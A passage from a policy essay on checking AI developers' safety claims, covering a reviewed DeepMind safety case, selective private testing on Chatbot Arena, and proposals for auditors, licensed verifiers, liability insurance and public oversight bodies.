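The reviewers expected to find a description of the complete system, an analysis of its hazards and a list of the resulting safety requirements, but DeepMind had published none of these with the safety case. They couldn't tell whether the documents existed. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it purely as research. They held it to the standard for a release decision, so some of the gaps may matter less than the reviewers suggest.

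Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who need to keep evidence confidential say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. This would remove much of the ambiguity and make a refusal to show the evidence even in confidence much more suspicious.

The reviewers also worried that publishing criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases. DeepMind was criticized because it published its argument, while developers that publish nothing avoid this scrutiny. Where publication is voluntary, readers therefore need to compare a flawed safety case with other developers' decisions not to publish, as well as with an ideal safety case.

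### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI testing concerns a ranking of general quality rather than a safety filing. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the results they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

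If 27 versions are equally good and the noise in their scores is normally distributed, the highest score will overstate their quality by about two standard deviations of the noise. In practice the versions may differ in quality, and then private testing also helps the developer find a better model. New votes on the chosen version would gradually correct the error, but only if the ranking gave them enough weight.

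LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the paper's analysis, arguing that any developer could submit more models for testing, so those that chose to submit fewer were not treated unfairly. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try made no sense. These replies address fairness between developers more than the problem for readers. LMArena could keep the private scores confidential and still publish the number of versions tested, so readers would know how many the developer had chosen from.

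A regulator is usually worse placed than LMArena, which could count the private tests because they all took place on its own platform.

### Who should do the checking?

Many proposals let developers choose and pay their own auditors, subject to rules on independence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that in Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor must also have experience with experts in the safety of frontier AI models.

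In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts certain AI audits to register with the state from 2029, and SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-recognized verifiers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that a developer doesn't need an audit to do business in the state, although having one can reduce its legal liability. Auditors may not review their own earlier work. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a regulator that later learned of an omission could check whether the auditor had seen the missing result.

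LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this kind of arrangement has a basic flaw, because an auditor that depends on developers for work has a reason to be lenient. Rules against paying for a favourable result only partly solve this, since a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. A developer may also be able to choose an auditor that will miss a particular omission. Suppose each auditor independently has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking it. If the developer can sound out five auditors and tell which ones would overlook it, it has about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one.

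Supporters of private auditors reply that legislators and government agencies understand AI systems less well than developers do, and that fixed rules quickly become outdated. The government could instead set the goals and license competing private verifiers, which could keep their standards current. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would take this approach by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would also report to federal overseers.

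LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by underestimating it. An insurer would have a strong reason to ask for missing results, and could charge more if a developer refused to provide them. But it has little reason to care about losses above the policy's limit. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and a withheld result means that the accident is one percentage point more likely than the insurer thinks. Without that result, the insurer underestimates its own expected loss by $10 million, while the total expected harm is $100 million higher than it thinks. The worst accidents are also rare, so an insurer has few past claims to help it judge whether its questions are good enough.

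Public bodies don't depend on developers for business, but they need staff who can understand the evidence. New York has created an office to oversee large AI developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate their systems independently and help the office review safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The paper says the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, so much of the verification system has yet to be built. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

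According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both California bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared that state standards would conflict with national and international ones still being developed.

A checker's ability to find omissions depends as much on its access to records as on who employs it. An insurer or public inspector that reads only the finished report is no better placed than any other reader to notice what is missing, while a less independent auditor with access to the developer's test logs might find a failure the report left out. An executive order that California's governor signed on 18 September raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies. Verifiers on site could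 watch and count tests as they happen instead of reconstructing the number from a filing months later. They would still need the right to report what they saw without the company's permission, and protection from dismissal if the company disliked the report.
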